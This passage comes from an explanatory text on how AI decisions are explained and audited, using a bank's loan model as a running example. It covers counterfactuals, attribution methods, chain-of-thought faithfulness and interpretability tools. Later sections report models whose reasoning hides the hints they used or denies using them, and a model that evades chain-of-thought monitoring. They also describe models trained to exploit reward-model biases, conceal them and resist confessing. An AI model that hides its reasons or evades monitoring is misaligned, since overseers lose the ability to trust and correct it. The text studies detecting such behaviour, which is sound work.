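(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of n. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or n, which forces the fitted sum to match the model exactly at the baseline and at the applicant. LIME with the developer's own choice of weights, as in the loan calculation, generally misses her true score by a little.

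### Counterfactuals: the smallest change that flips the decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, recommend telling people what would have had to be different for the decision to change. In its simplest form, the developer searches for an altered input x′ that makes

D(x, x′) as small as possible, provided that the model's decision on x′ is the one the person wanted

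The refused applicant has three answers, so there are three single changes to try:

| Change | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No stable income | 20 | refuse |
| No missed payment | 70 | approve |
| Long credit history | 60 | approve |

The bank can tell the applicant that she would have got the loan if she had never missed a payment or if she had a long credit history. Anyone with access to the model can check this by running it twice. The explanation needs no baseline or numbers. Wachter and colleagues discuss such statements as a way to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a different one next time, and a court ruling has since favoured this kind of information.

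The developer still has to choose the distance D. If every answer counts the same, the two successful changes tie, even though the applicant can wait for her credit history to lengthen but can't undo the missed payment. With real data, the developer also has to decide how many extra years of history count as much as an extra thousand pounds of income. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that a counterfactual can be perfectly faithful and still useless, for instance if it requires someone to change their age or race. Developers can rule out such changes, or offer several different counterfactuals and let the person pick a realistic one.

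Some people need more than one change to get a different decision. For instance, an applicant with no stable income, a missed payment and a short credit history needs a stable income and either a clean payment record or a longer history. A counterfactual also describes only how the model responds to a change, not what else the change would affect in the applicant's life. If he takes a new job to get a stable income, the change of employer may alter other entries on his application.

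Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, instead look for the smallest set of facts that was enough to produce the decision. For the refused applicant, the missed payment and the short history were enough, since her income made no difference. The missed payment alone leads to refusal in three of four cases, or 75% of the time if all four are equally common. A developer can accept this weaker guarantee to get a shorter explanation.

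Wang and colleagues proposed this method partly because LIME and SHAP test models on altered inputs that may be very unlikely or impossible. A model's accuracy on real applicants doesn't show how it will treat an 18-year-old with 30 years of credit history. Their method therefore estimates how features occur together in the data and uses that estimate to fill in missing features. The method works well only if the estimate is good, and a set of sufficient facts doesn't show the applicant which of them she could change.

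### Disagreement between methods

Data scientists often run several of these methods on the same decision and get different explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods in their jobs, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Nearly all thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers, which are on different scales. They cared whether the methods agreed on which features mattered most, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome.

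Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. Two were LIME and Kernel SHAP, and the other four use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each input changes. For a neural network that predicted defendants' risk scores from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation). Agreement was lower on a credit dataset with 20 features. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both used the same patches, but two of the gradient methods, which score individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

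When the researchers showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations, the practitioners either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know how to choose in 86% of their responses. This leaves room for abuse, and people can use such tools to make a biased model look fair.

Some of the disagreement is harmless. The three attributions for the refused applicant differ because they compare her with different people. Attributions with opposite signs can both be right, since an average income helps an applicant compared with poorer people and hurts her compared with richer ones. Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of such assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. The checklist would help an auditor. For the applicant, the bank could state the comparison in its explanation: "Compared with our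 best customers, you lost 30 points for the missed payment and 20 for your short credit history."

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) tries another remedy, training the model so that different explanation methods agree more often. This may help a bank avoid some contradictory explanations, but methods that agree can still both be wrong.

### An impossibility theorem for attribution

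Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large class of attribution methods cannot reliably show what would happen if a feature changed, which is what applicants care about most. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to features add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's share depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradient along a path from the baseline to the input.

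The theorem has two conditions. First, the feature must be able to take any value in an interval around the applicant's, and some of the baseline must lie outside the range of changes she is asking about. Second, the family of possible models must include ones that behave, near her value, in each of the ways she wants to tell apart, and that consist of straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition, but linear models, for which attribution works well, don't.

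Suppose, then, that someone sees only the attribution and has to decide which of two behaviours the model has near the applicant, such as rising or falling with income. Take the lowest probability of a correct answer over all the models that rise, and the lowest over all the models that fall. The theorem states that

lowest probability (rising) + lowest probability (falling) ≤ 1

A coin flip already achieves a sum of 1, so the attribution guarantees nothing better.

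Suppose two banks score applicants on income alone, and both give 50 points to someone with no income and 60 to someone who earns £30,000. At the first bank, the score rises steadily with income. At the second, it climbs to 70 at £20,000 and then falls, passing 60 at £30,000. With zero income as the baseline, a complete method must give the £30,000 earner's income +10 at both banks, yet a raise would help her at the first and hurt her at the second. The attribution depends on the model's score at a distant baseline, so the developer can't tell from the +10 whether a raise would help her.

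Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on the measured risk to patients. This does not follow in general, just as the zero for credit history does not mean that the applicant's history is irrelevant. The misreading is the same in both cases, although the theorem does not cover the loan model, because that model's features have only two values each.

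The theorem covers worst cases, so explanations of a model trained on real data might be more reliable. The researchers tested this with neural networks on real tables and images. They used each method's explanations to judge whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than random guessing on both questions. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did better on simple tables, but on images every method was about as good as chance.

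Defenders of attribution can fairly reply that it was only meant to account for the difference from a baseline, which it does exactly. But ordinary readers are unlikely to distinguish this from predicting what would happen if a feature changed, especially if the explanation comes with a refusal. For questions about changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a much simpler method: change the feature and run the model again, as many times as necessary. This is the same as checking a counterfactual, and the theorem doesn't apply to it. A bank can run its own model as often as it likes, so it has little reason to infer the effect of a change from an attribution when it can test the change directly.

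*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attribution to single features can fail even for very simple functions if they contain one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring whole groups. In the loan model, income and history could share one score, which would avoid splitting the 20 points they earn only together. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. The proof uses the Rashomon effect. If two features carry nearly the same information, one good model may rely on the first and another on the second. A bank that retrains its model every month could therefore give two identical applicants different main reasons in different months.

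### How practitioners check their explanations

Since a post-hoc explanation can be wrong, someone has to test it. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post-hoc methods in a recent project. About 70% of the 34 worked in universities, and about 70% had used feature attribution, spread over 16 different techniques. They could give more than one answer about how they had evaluated whether the explanations were correct:

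| How they checked | Share |
|---|---|
| Compared the explanation with expert knowledge | 44.1% |
| Ran sanity checks suited to the problem | 38.2% |
| Used a quantitative measure | 35.3% |
| Did not check, but the explanation matched their expectations | 14.7% |
| Ran a user study | 11.8% |
| Did not check and were unsure whether it was correct | 8.8% |

The most common way to check an explanation is to compare it with expert knowledge, but this is a poor test of whether the explanation is faithful to the model. In the pneumonia case, an accurate explanation would have reported that the model treated asthma as a sign of low risk. Any physician would have called that wrong, yet it was true of the model and the most important thing to know about it. A mismatch with expert knowledge can show that something is wrong, but not whether the fault is in the model or in the explanation. If both happen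 to match what the expert believes, nobody investigates further.

User satisfaction doesn't show that an explanation is correct. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) tested Kernel SHAP and two other explanation methods with ten novices and ten experts. The novices tended to rate the explanations more highly, while the experts complained more about missing detail. The difference in ratings was not quite statistically significant, and the ratings measured satisfaction and trust, not whether the explanations were correct.

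In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, 44.1% of respondents said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Slightly over half chose their method because it was easy to use or well documented, and 29.4% because rigorous research supported it. Still, about three quarters said the explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. The researchers caution that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer.

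Moshkovitz and colleagues blame the order in which the field has developed, with methods first and goals later. They used a language model to classify 617 papers from leading machine-learning conferences. By its classification, 77% mainly proposed a new method, 11% formally defined their goal, and 11% included a study with human users. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88%. One objection is that deep learning also advanced by trial and error, long before anyone had a theory of it. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that deep learning had a clear measure of success, the accuracy of its predictions, and that explanation has nothing comparable. They name counterfactuals as one of the few kinds of explanation with a precise goal that an experiment can test.

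## Asking the model to explain itself

A language model can explain its decision without any extra tool. If a bank gives a language model a loan application as text, the applicant can ask the model why it refused her, in everyday words and in as much detail as she likes, and then ask about anything she didn't understand. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, point out that non-experts find specialised explanation methods hard to use unless developers build an interface, whereas a model's own explanation appears in the conversation.

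MYCIN also answered questions about its advice, but it looked up the answers in a record of the rules it had run. A language model keeps no such record in words. It generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text. Ordinary training doesn't require the explanation to match the process that produced the decision, so an explanation can sound right without being faithful to that process.

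### Before and after the answer

A chain of thought is the text a model writes before its answer. The model reads this text as it continues, so the chain can affect the answer. In multi-step arithmetic, the chain may contain intermediate results that the model uses, and a reader can check them. But the chain leaves out the calculation behind each word, and it may continue after the model has settled on an answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which models kept writing out reasoning long after that point.

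An explanation the model gives after its answer can't have influenced that answer, but it can address the exact question someone asks, such as whether a longer credit history would have helped. The model can reread the application and its own decision, though it may just come up with a reason that fits both, as an outsider would.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists three ways a chain of thought can be unfaithful. It can justify a conclusion the model had already reached. It can help the model calculate without showing a reader how the calculation works. It can also hide information in ordinary-looking text.

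### Planting a hint

Researchers usually test faithfulness by adding a hint to the model's input. Suppose the refused applicant's friend applies to a bank that uses a language model. He has a stable income, a missed payment and a long credit history, and the model approves him. The developer adds a sentence to his application, "The branch manager thinks we should refuse this one", and runs the model again. If the model refuses him, and keeps doing so when the developer repeats the test, the added sentence caused the change, because nothing else is different.

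The developer then reads the explanation. If the decision changed but the explanation cites the missed payment and never mentions the manager, it is unfaithful, because the missed payment was in both versions of the application and can't explain the change. If the added sentence made no difference, the developer checks for the opposite mistake, an explanation that cites the manager's opinion as a reason.

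Turpin and colleagues made the problem widely known in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), they added text suggesting a particular answer. The models' answers shifted considerably, but their chains of thought never mentioned the added text. The same paper describes later tests on reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. Some of these models wrote that they saw no hints in the question, even though the tests showed they were using one.

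Reasoning models still do better than older ones. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that they mention hints significantly more often, even after allowing for false claims. But *Lie to Me* (2026) reports faithfulness rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, depending on the model, and the figures also depend on who or what judges whether a chain acknowledges the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that the way the hint reaches the model matters too. So a developer can't assume that a rate from someone else's test applies to her own product.

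Developers also monitor chains of thought for misbehaviour, either by reading them or by having another model read them. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra could evade such monitoring under adversarial conditions. Gizmodo quoted the company as finding a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both publish some tests of faithfulness but use different methods, and that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set.

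One objection to the hint test is that it penalises omissions. Any short explanation leaves something out, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is a fair point about chains of thought in general, since they may accurately show some of the steps that led to an answer. It is less convincing when someone asks why the bank refused a loan. If the manager's opinion decided the case, an explanation without it omits the reason the applicant most needs to know.

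Another objection is that real questions rarely contain planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used naturally worded questions instead, such as whether A is smaller than B and then whether B is larger than A. Misleading chains of thought still appeared, but rarely, and the paper stresses that most chains are informative. It concludes that a chain of thought is better for spotting unreliable answers than for certifying good ones.

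Defenders also argue that a chain tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right, a finding that *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites from two earlier studies. This is reassuring for long calculations, but probably less so for a loan decision, which a model may be able to make without writing out a chain.

### Asking what would have changed the answer

The previous section recommended telling a refused applicant the smallest change that would have got her the loan. A language model can offer such a counterfactual itself, and *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these counterfactuals are correct.

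Researchers gave seven language models simple prediction tasks, such as whether a person of a given age and education earned more than $50,000. Each task had two to four features, and the researchers ran every possible combination, at most 1,936 per task, which showed them exactly where each model's answer changed. They then asked each model to revise a case so that the model would have given the other answer, and gave the revised case to the same model in a new conversation.

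When the researchers set no limit on the size of the change, the models' suggestions worked 97% of the time on the income task, but the changes were much larger than necessary. When asked to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest house in the data, with four floors, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, in 46% of cases. A bank could give equally useless advice by telling the refused applicant that she needed both a clean payment record and a long credit history when either would have been enough.

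When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the suggestions on the income task worked only 36% of the time, because most were now too small. Across all the models and tasks, the share of suggestions that were exactly the smallest successful change rose from 2.9% to 14.9%, and no model exceeded 32% on any task. Suggesting too small a change is a worse mistake for an applicant, who might spend a year making the change and then be refused again.

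The researchers checked whether the models failed because their answers varied too much with the wording of the question to have a fixed point at which they flip. When they reworded the income question 50 times for one model, 91.4% of its failed suggestions failed every time. They also checked whether models could work out which of two changes was smaller, and o3 did this perfectly in a separate test. The researchers then read 30 chains of thought from a reasoning model and found that it never tried to predict its own answers. It wrote about the decision as if another model had made it. Instructing it to predict its own answers raised its success rate on house prices only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

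The seven models are now dated, but Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its performance on these tasks, so newer models may not be better. They suspect that training causes the problem because it never rewards a model for correctly predicting what it would do in another conversation. Until that changes, a developer who wants to offer counterfactuals can search for them by running the model on altered applications and use the language model only to put the result into words.

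### Training models to explain themselves better

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward a model for chains of thought that reveal what it would do in a slightly different case. They run the model on pairs of questions that differ only in whether they include a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion. A second language model, the simulator, then reads the version with the hint, along with the first model's chain of thought and answer, and predicts that model's answer to the version without the hint. If the prediction is correct, the chain of thought counts as faithful.

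If the simulator is wrong, the original model gets up to ten attempts to rewrite its chain so that it plainly states the hint's influence. Training then makes the faithful chains more likely and the unfaithful ones less likely, and the process repeats for up to six rounds. The model can still follow hints, as long as its chain states their influence.

In one example, a woman asks whether she was wrong to eat the donut her husband was saving, and adds that she thinks the answer is no. Before training, the model agrees with her and doesn't mention her opinion as a reason. After training, it explains why eating the donut was wrong, writes "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and then answers no.

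Simple accuracy would be a misleading measure of success. The hints that Hase and Potts kept for testing changed the answers of one model, gpt-oss-120b, only 16% of the time, so someone who always guessed "the hint made no difference" would be right in 84% of cases. They use this measure instead:

G-mean = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared)

The guesser now scores zero, because he never detects an influenced answer. Training raised this measure by about 35 points with planted hints, and by 31 to 48 points on the four datasets in the main experiment. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the share of influenced answers detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

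The low rate of false alarms suggests that the model has not merely learned to add a confession, since a model that confessed indiscriminately would often blame hints that made no difference. The improvement also carried over to types of hint that the model had not seen in training. Training was much more effective than asking for honesty. Hase and Potts tried several prompts, including one that described the whole test to the model, and training beat the best of them by 25 points.

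The improvement doesn't generalise well, however. Hase and Potts also had a language model write more varied pairs of questions, for example by asking for the least of something instead of the most. On these pairs, training improved the simulator's predictions by only about 2 points, and on two of the four datasets this was because the model's answers became more consistent, not because its chains of thought explained more. Training on one kind of pair did not help with the other. Training also raised the G-mean from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one. A bank that trained its model to admit to following a manager's recommendation could not assume that it would also admit to following a warning.

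Li and colleagues instead trained models to predict how their answers would change if the hint were removed. Before training, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, although the hint made a difference in roughly half of the test questions. After training, it correctly predicted whether the answer would change, and to what, in 83.4% of cases.

Training a model to explain itself has an awkward side effect, because it can also change the model's decisions. The examples then describe a model that no longer exists. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, studied this problem by training models to minimise

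error in the explanations + λ × change in the model's ordinary answers

The second term keeps the model's behaviour close to the original, and λ sets how strongly. Training still changes the behaviour somewhat, so the researchers could examine cases where the original and trained models responded differently to removing a hint. Although every explanation in the training data described the original model, when the two models disagreed, the trained model's explanations matched its own behaviour 79% of the time on multiple-choice questions with hints, 82% on moral judgments and 63% on refusals of requests. Without the second term, the explanations matched the original model better.

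This is useful for developers, who retrain models often and would rather not collect new explanations every time. In another experiment, Guo and colleagues taught a model to answer invented nonsense questions without showing it any explanations of those answers. It still described the effect of a hint correctly for 90.5% of the questions. In an experiment that deliberately included wrong explanations in the training data, the training still worked as long as about 70% of the explanations were right. But each model learned to explain only one kind of influence, and the researchers leave open whether broader training would work as well.

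### The test for privileged access

When a trained model correctly predicts its own behaviour, it may be drawing on something inside itself, or it may have learned patterns that any observer could learn from the same examples. Researchers call the first possibility privileged access. To test for it, they train one model to predict its own answers and a second model to predict the first model's answers from the same examples. They then compare the two on new questions. If the first model predicts its own answers better than the second model does, that is evidence for privileged access.

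Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, ran this test with questions such as whether a model's next number in a sequence would be odd or even. They asked about a property of the answer because a model asked to predict its whole answer could just produce it. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting itself from 32.6% to 49.4%. When the researchers trained both Llama 70B and GPT-4o to predict Llama, Llama was 17 points more accurate, although GPT-4o is generally more capable. But the method failed on harder tasks, such as predicting properties of a story the model would write.

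Li and colleagues found an even larger difference with planted hints. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same examples of Qwen's behaviour, exactly predicted the hint's effect on Qwen in 58.1% of cases, while Qwen did so in 83.4%. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) claims that leading models have privileged access without being trained for it.

The main objection is that the two models differ in more than whose behaviour they predict. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that differences in their training data or design could produce the same result. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research supporting this objection. Models were better at predicting other models that resembled them, and their advantage in predicting themselves was no larger than expected given that every model resembles itself most.

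Some of Li and colleagues' own results fit this explanation. They also trained models to describe what various internal features of Llama-3.1-8B respond to, and had another language model score the descriptions out of 100:

| Model describing Llama-3.1-8B | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, an earlier version | 77.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions | 77.1 |
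| Qwen3-8B, an unrelated model | 70.3 |

Llama's close relatives described Llama as well as it described itself. In the experiment with hints, Li and colleagues compared Qwen only with Llama, so a close relative of Qwen might have done nearly as well as Qwen did.

Guo and colleagues' result is harder to explain by resemblance, because the original model is about as similar to the trained model as another model could be, yet the explanations still matched the trained model when the two disagreed. Resemblance could still account for the result, since the trained model resembles itself more closely than it resembles the original. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models on a wider range of behaviour, mostly from real conversations. The models became better at predicting themselves, but the researchers do not claim that this comes from privileged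 access. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* accepts that models predict their own behaviour better than other models can predict it, and attributes this to the concepts each model has learned, but finds no evidence in these experiments that models are aware of how they process information.

The dispute matters less to a bank than to researchers. If a model's explanations of its loan decisions are accurate, an applicant is no worse off if a second model could have given the same ones. The bank still has to find out whether they are accurate. Even Li and colleagues, who are optimistic about self-explanation, say that when the stakes are high, developers must always check a model's explanations by running experiments on the model or examining its internals.

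## Reading the model's internal computation

A developer can record every number a language model computes between reading a loan application and writing "refuse". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from those numbers how the model produced its output. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes their work as based on the belief that neural networks have mechanisms that people can understand and that careful study can uncover.

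A model's own account of how it reached an answer can be wrong, which is one reason to examine its internal computation. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, for the sum of 36 and 59 and then how it got the answer. It answered 95 and described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But internally, one part of the model estimated that the sum was near 92, while another part worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together, these results gave 95. The researchers think the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add separately.

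Tests of inputs and outputs have a different weakness, because different calculations can produce the same results. The loan formula and the scorecard reach the same eight decisions, so nobody can tell from those decisions which one a bank uses. With a large model, a developer can also try only a tiny share of the possible inputs and may miss the ones that trigger harmful behaviour.

### What an activation is

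A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer changes the numbers by processing each token separately and by moving information from earlier tokens to later ones. An activation is the list of numbers for one token at one layer.

Activations are hard to read because a single number rarely stands for a single thing. Models seem to represent more concepts than they have numbers for, so the concepts have to share. Suppose a tiny model stores three facts about an applicant in two numbers:

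stable income = (1, 0)

missed payment = (−0.5, 0.87)

long history = (−0.5, −0.87)

The refused applicant has a stable income and a missed payment, so the model adds the first two patterns and gets (0.5, 0.87). Neither number means much alone, but a developer who knew the three patterns could recover both facts.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder searches for such patterns. The developer gives it activations from a large amount of text, and it learns to rebuild each activation from a few patterns in a dictionary. In a basic version, training minimises

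‖h − (f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …)‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

where h is the activation, each d is a pattern, and each f is the strength of that pattern, which can't be negative. The first term is the reconstruction error, and λ is the price of using patterns. The price matters because several combinations may fit. In the tiny model, (0.5, 0.87) also equals two stable incomes plus two missed payments plus one long history. The penalty favours the simpler combination, one stable income and one missed payment.

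Researchers call these patterns "features", though they differ from the input features on an application form. They come without names, so a person or a language model reads the passages where a feature is most active and labels it with what those passages have in common. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that training rewards only accurate reconstruction, not readable features, and that labelling is the slowest and least reliable stage.

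Researchers check a label by testing how well it predicts where else the feature will be active. A label can pass this test even if it describes something that only tends to occur alongside what the feature responds to. A more convincing test is to intervene, changing the feature's strength while the model runs to see whether the output changes as the label implies.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how the active features led to one output for one prompt, which a list of those features doesn't show. To make these graphs, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement for part of Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features in place of the original neurons. For each prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. They removed the weak links and grouped similar features by hand until the diagram was small enough to read.

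The replacement model doesn't reproduce the original exactly. The researchers put the difference into "error nodes", which they can't interpret. They also copied, but didn't explain, how the original model moves information between tokens. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to cover that step.

Since the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers test it on the original model. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Texas linked the features for Dallas to the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the original model answered "Sacramento". If the graph had been wrong about the role of the Texas features, this swap would probably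 not have produced "Sacramento".

Most of the effort goes into training the replacement and studying each graph, which takes a person hours. The open tool *circuit-tracer* can calculate a graph for any model that already has a trained replacement, but someone still has to interpret it.

### A rhyming couplet, from prompt to explanation

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to continue a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected the model, which produces one word at a time, to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

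Tracing the word "rabbit" backwards through the graph led to the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. There, features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for two possible rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then contributed to the final word, and also to the word "like" through features that are active before comparisons.

The researchers tested this by changing the features at the line break. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model used a different transition that suited "habit". In another test, they suppressed both rhymes and activated a feature for "green". This changed the final word only when they did it at the line break. They also activated either "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time.

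A developer could explain the result to a lay reader like this: "Before it started the second line, the model had already identified 'rabbit' as a possible rhyme, and this influenced the words leading up to it." Experiments support both halves of this explanation, but it applies only to this couplet. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their features missed it. *What's the plan?* (2026), a study of planning in more models, notes that writing a rhyming line requires little planning.

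### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The developer gives it activations and a question in ordinary English, such as "Is the text positive?", and it answers in words. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues made oracles by training copies of the models they wanted to study.

The researchers trained the oracle on about a million examples with known answers. In some, the original model had instructions, such as to act like a pirate, and the oracle answered questions about the model's behaviour. In others, the oracle answered yes/no questions about a text or predicted the words before or after the activations it received. Training took 10 hours of processor time on a high-end chip for a model with 8 billion parameters, and 90 hours for one with 70 billion. Once trained, the oracle needs little computation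 to answer each question.

To check the oracle's answers, the researchers used models with known secrets. Twenty of these models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading internals. On two of the three kinds of secret tested, the oracle matched or beat the best method that doesn't use internals, which is as simple as getting the model to finish a sentence like "The secret is".

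A correct answer doesn't prove that the oracle found the information the model used. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that. Suppose a bank asks an oracle whether the branch manager's opinion influenced a refusal. The oracle may recover the sentence about the manager and say yes, even if that sentence made no difference. Removing the sentence and running the model again would be a better test.

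### Natural-language autoencoders

With an activation oracle, the developer has to know what to ask. A natural-language autoencoder instead describes an activation in a few short passages of English, without a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy turns an activation into a description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which they measure as

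variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the mean activation, and 1 is perfect. The Claude models in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This method takes a lot of computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token becomes impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens. A sparse autoencoder takes much less computation to run.

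The descriptions helped Anthropic find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. They suggested that the model treated the user as a native speaker of that language well before it answered. The researchers suspected that some training examples had questions translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they found such examples in the data.

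They also returned to the carrot couplet, this time with Opus 4.6. The description of the model's activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, converted both versions of the description back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. "Rabbit" disappeared from the end of the line, and "mouse" or "house" usually replaced it, though the method worked cleanly only about half the time. This supports the idea that the description captured something the model used.

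But the descriptions contain many false statements. One mentioned a verse that was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared at several tokens. They recommend using the descriptions to form hypotheses and checking them with other methods. In one case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a problem whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand, and an attribution graph confirmed this.

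*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* makes the more basic objection that accurate reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activation. The description may still be wrong about what the activation does. Suppose an activation in the bank's model is described as "loan application, cautious tone, refusal likely". This might be enough to rebuild the activation, but the applicant would not learn why the bank refused her.

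An experiment in *how robust are natural language autoencoders* supports the objection. Training normally starts from another model's guesses about what the model under study might be thinking. When training started from entirely implausible guesses, the autoencoder reconstructed activations almost as accurately, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible. A high reconstruction score therefore can't show that a description is true.

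### Auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour and ask people or AI agents to find it. Because the researchers know the answer, they can measure which tools help.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed would earn a high score from a reward model, a program that grades answers during training. They gave the model invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and then trained it to act on 47 of them and hide the reason. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams discovered the hidden objective.

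Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with an AI agent as the investigator. The agent had to discover that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited biases in reward models. With a natural-language autoencoder, the agent could succeed without seeing any of the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. When natural-language autoencoders were trained on a later layer, their output revealed individual habits but never mentioned reward models. The agent also did well without the autoencoder when it could search only the part of the training data that contained the invented documents.

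AuditBench is a broader test than one planted behaviour in one model. It has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, inventing citations and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, which makes four versions of each behaviour. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses per attempt and succeeded if any was right.

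With ordinary conversation alone, the agent won 35.5% of the time. The three best tools used no internals. In each, a second language model wrote many varied prompts, and the agent read the responses:

| What the model had to do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Continue a piece of plain text | 58.0% |
| Write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Continue an answer that someone else had begun | 51.6% |

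Tools that read or changed internals helped most with the easiest models, where the agent's average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. The agent did slightly worse with these tools on the models that had the stronger training against confessing. One behaviour was scepticism about regulating AI. In one version, the agent found it in 1 of 16 attempts with conversation alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. But it found the behaviour in 15 attempts with two of the tools that used only prompts.

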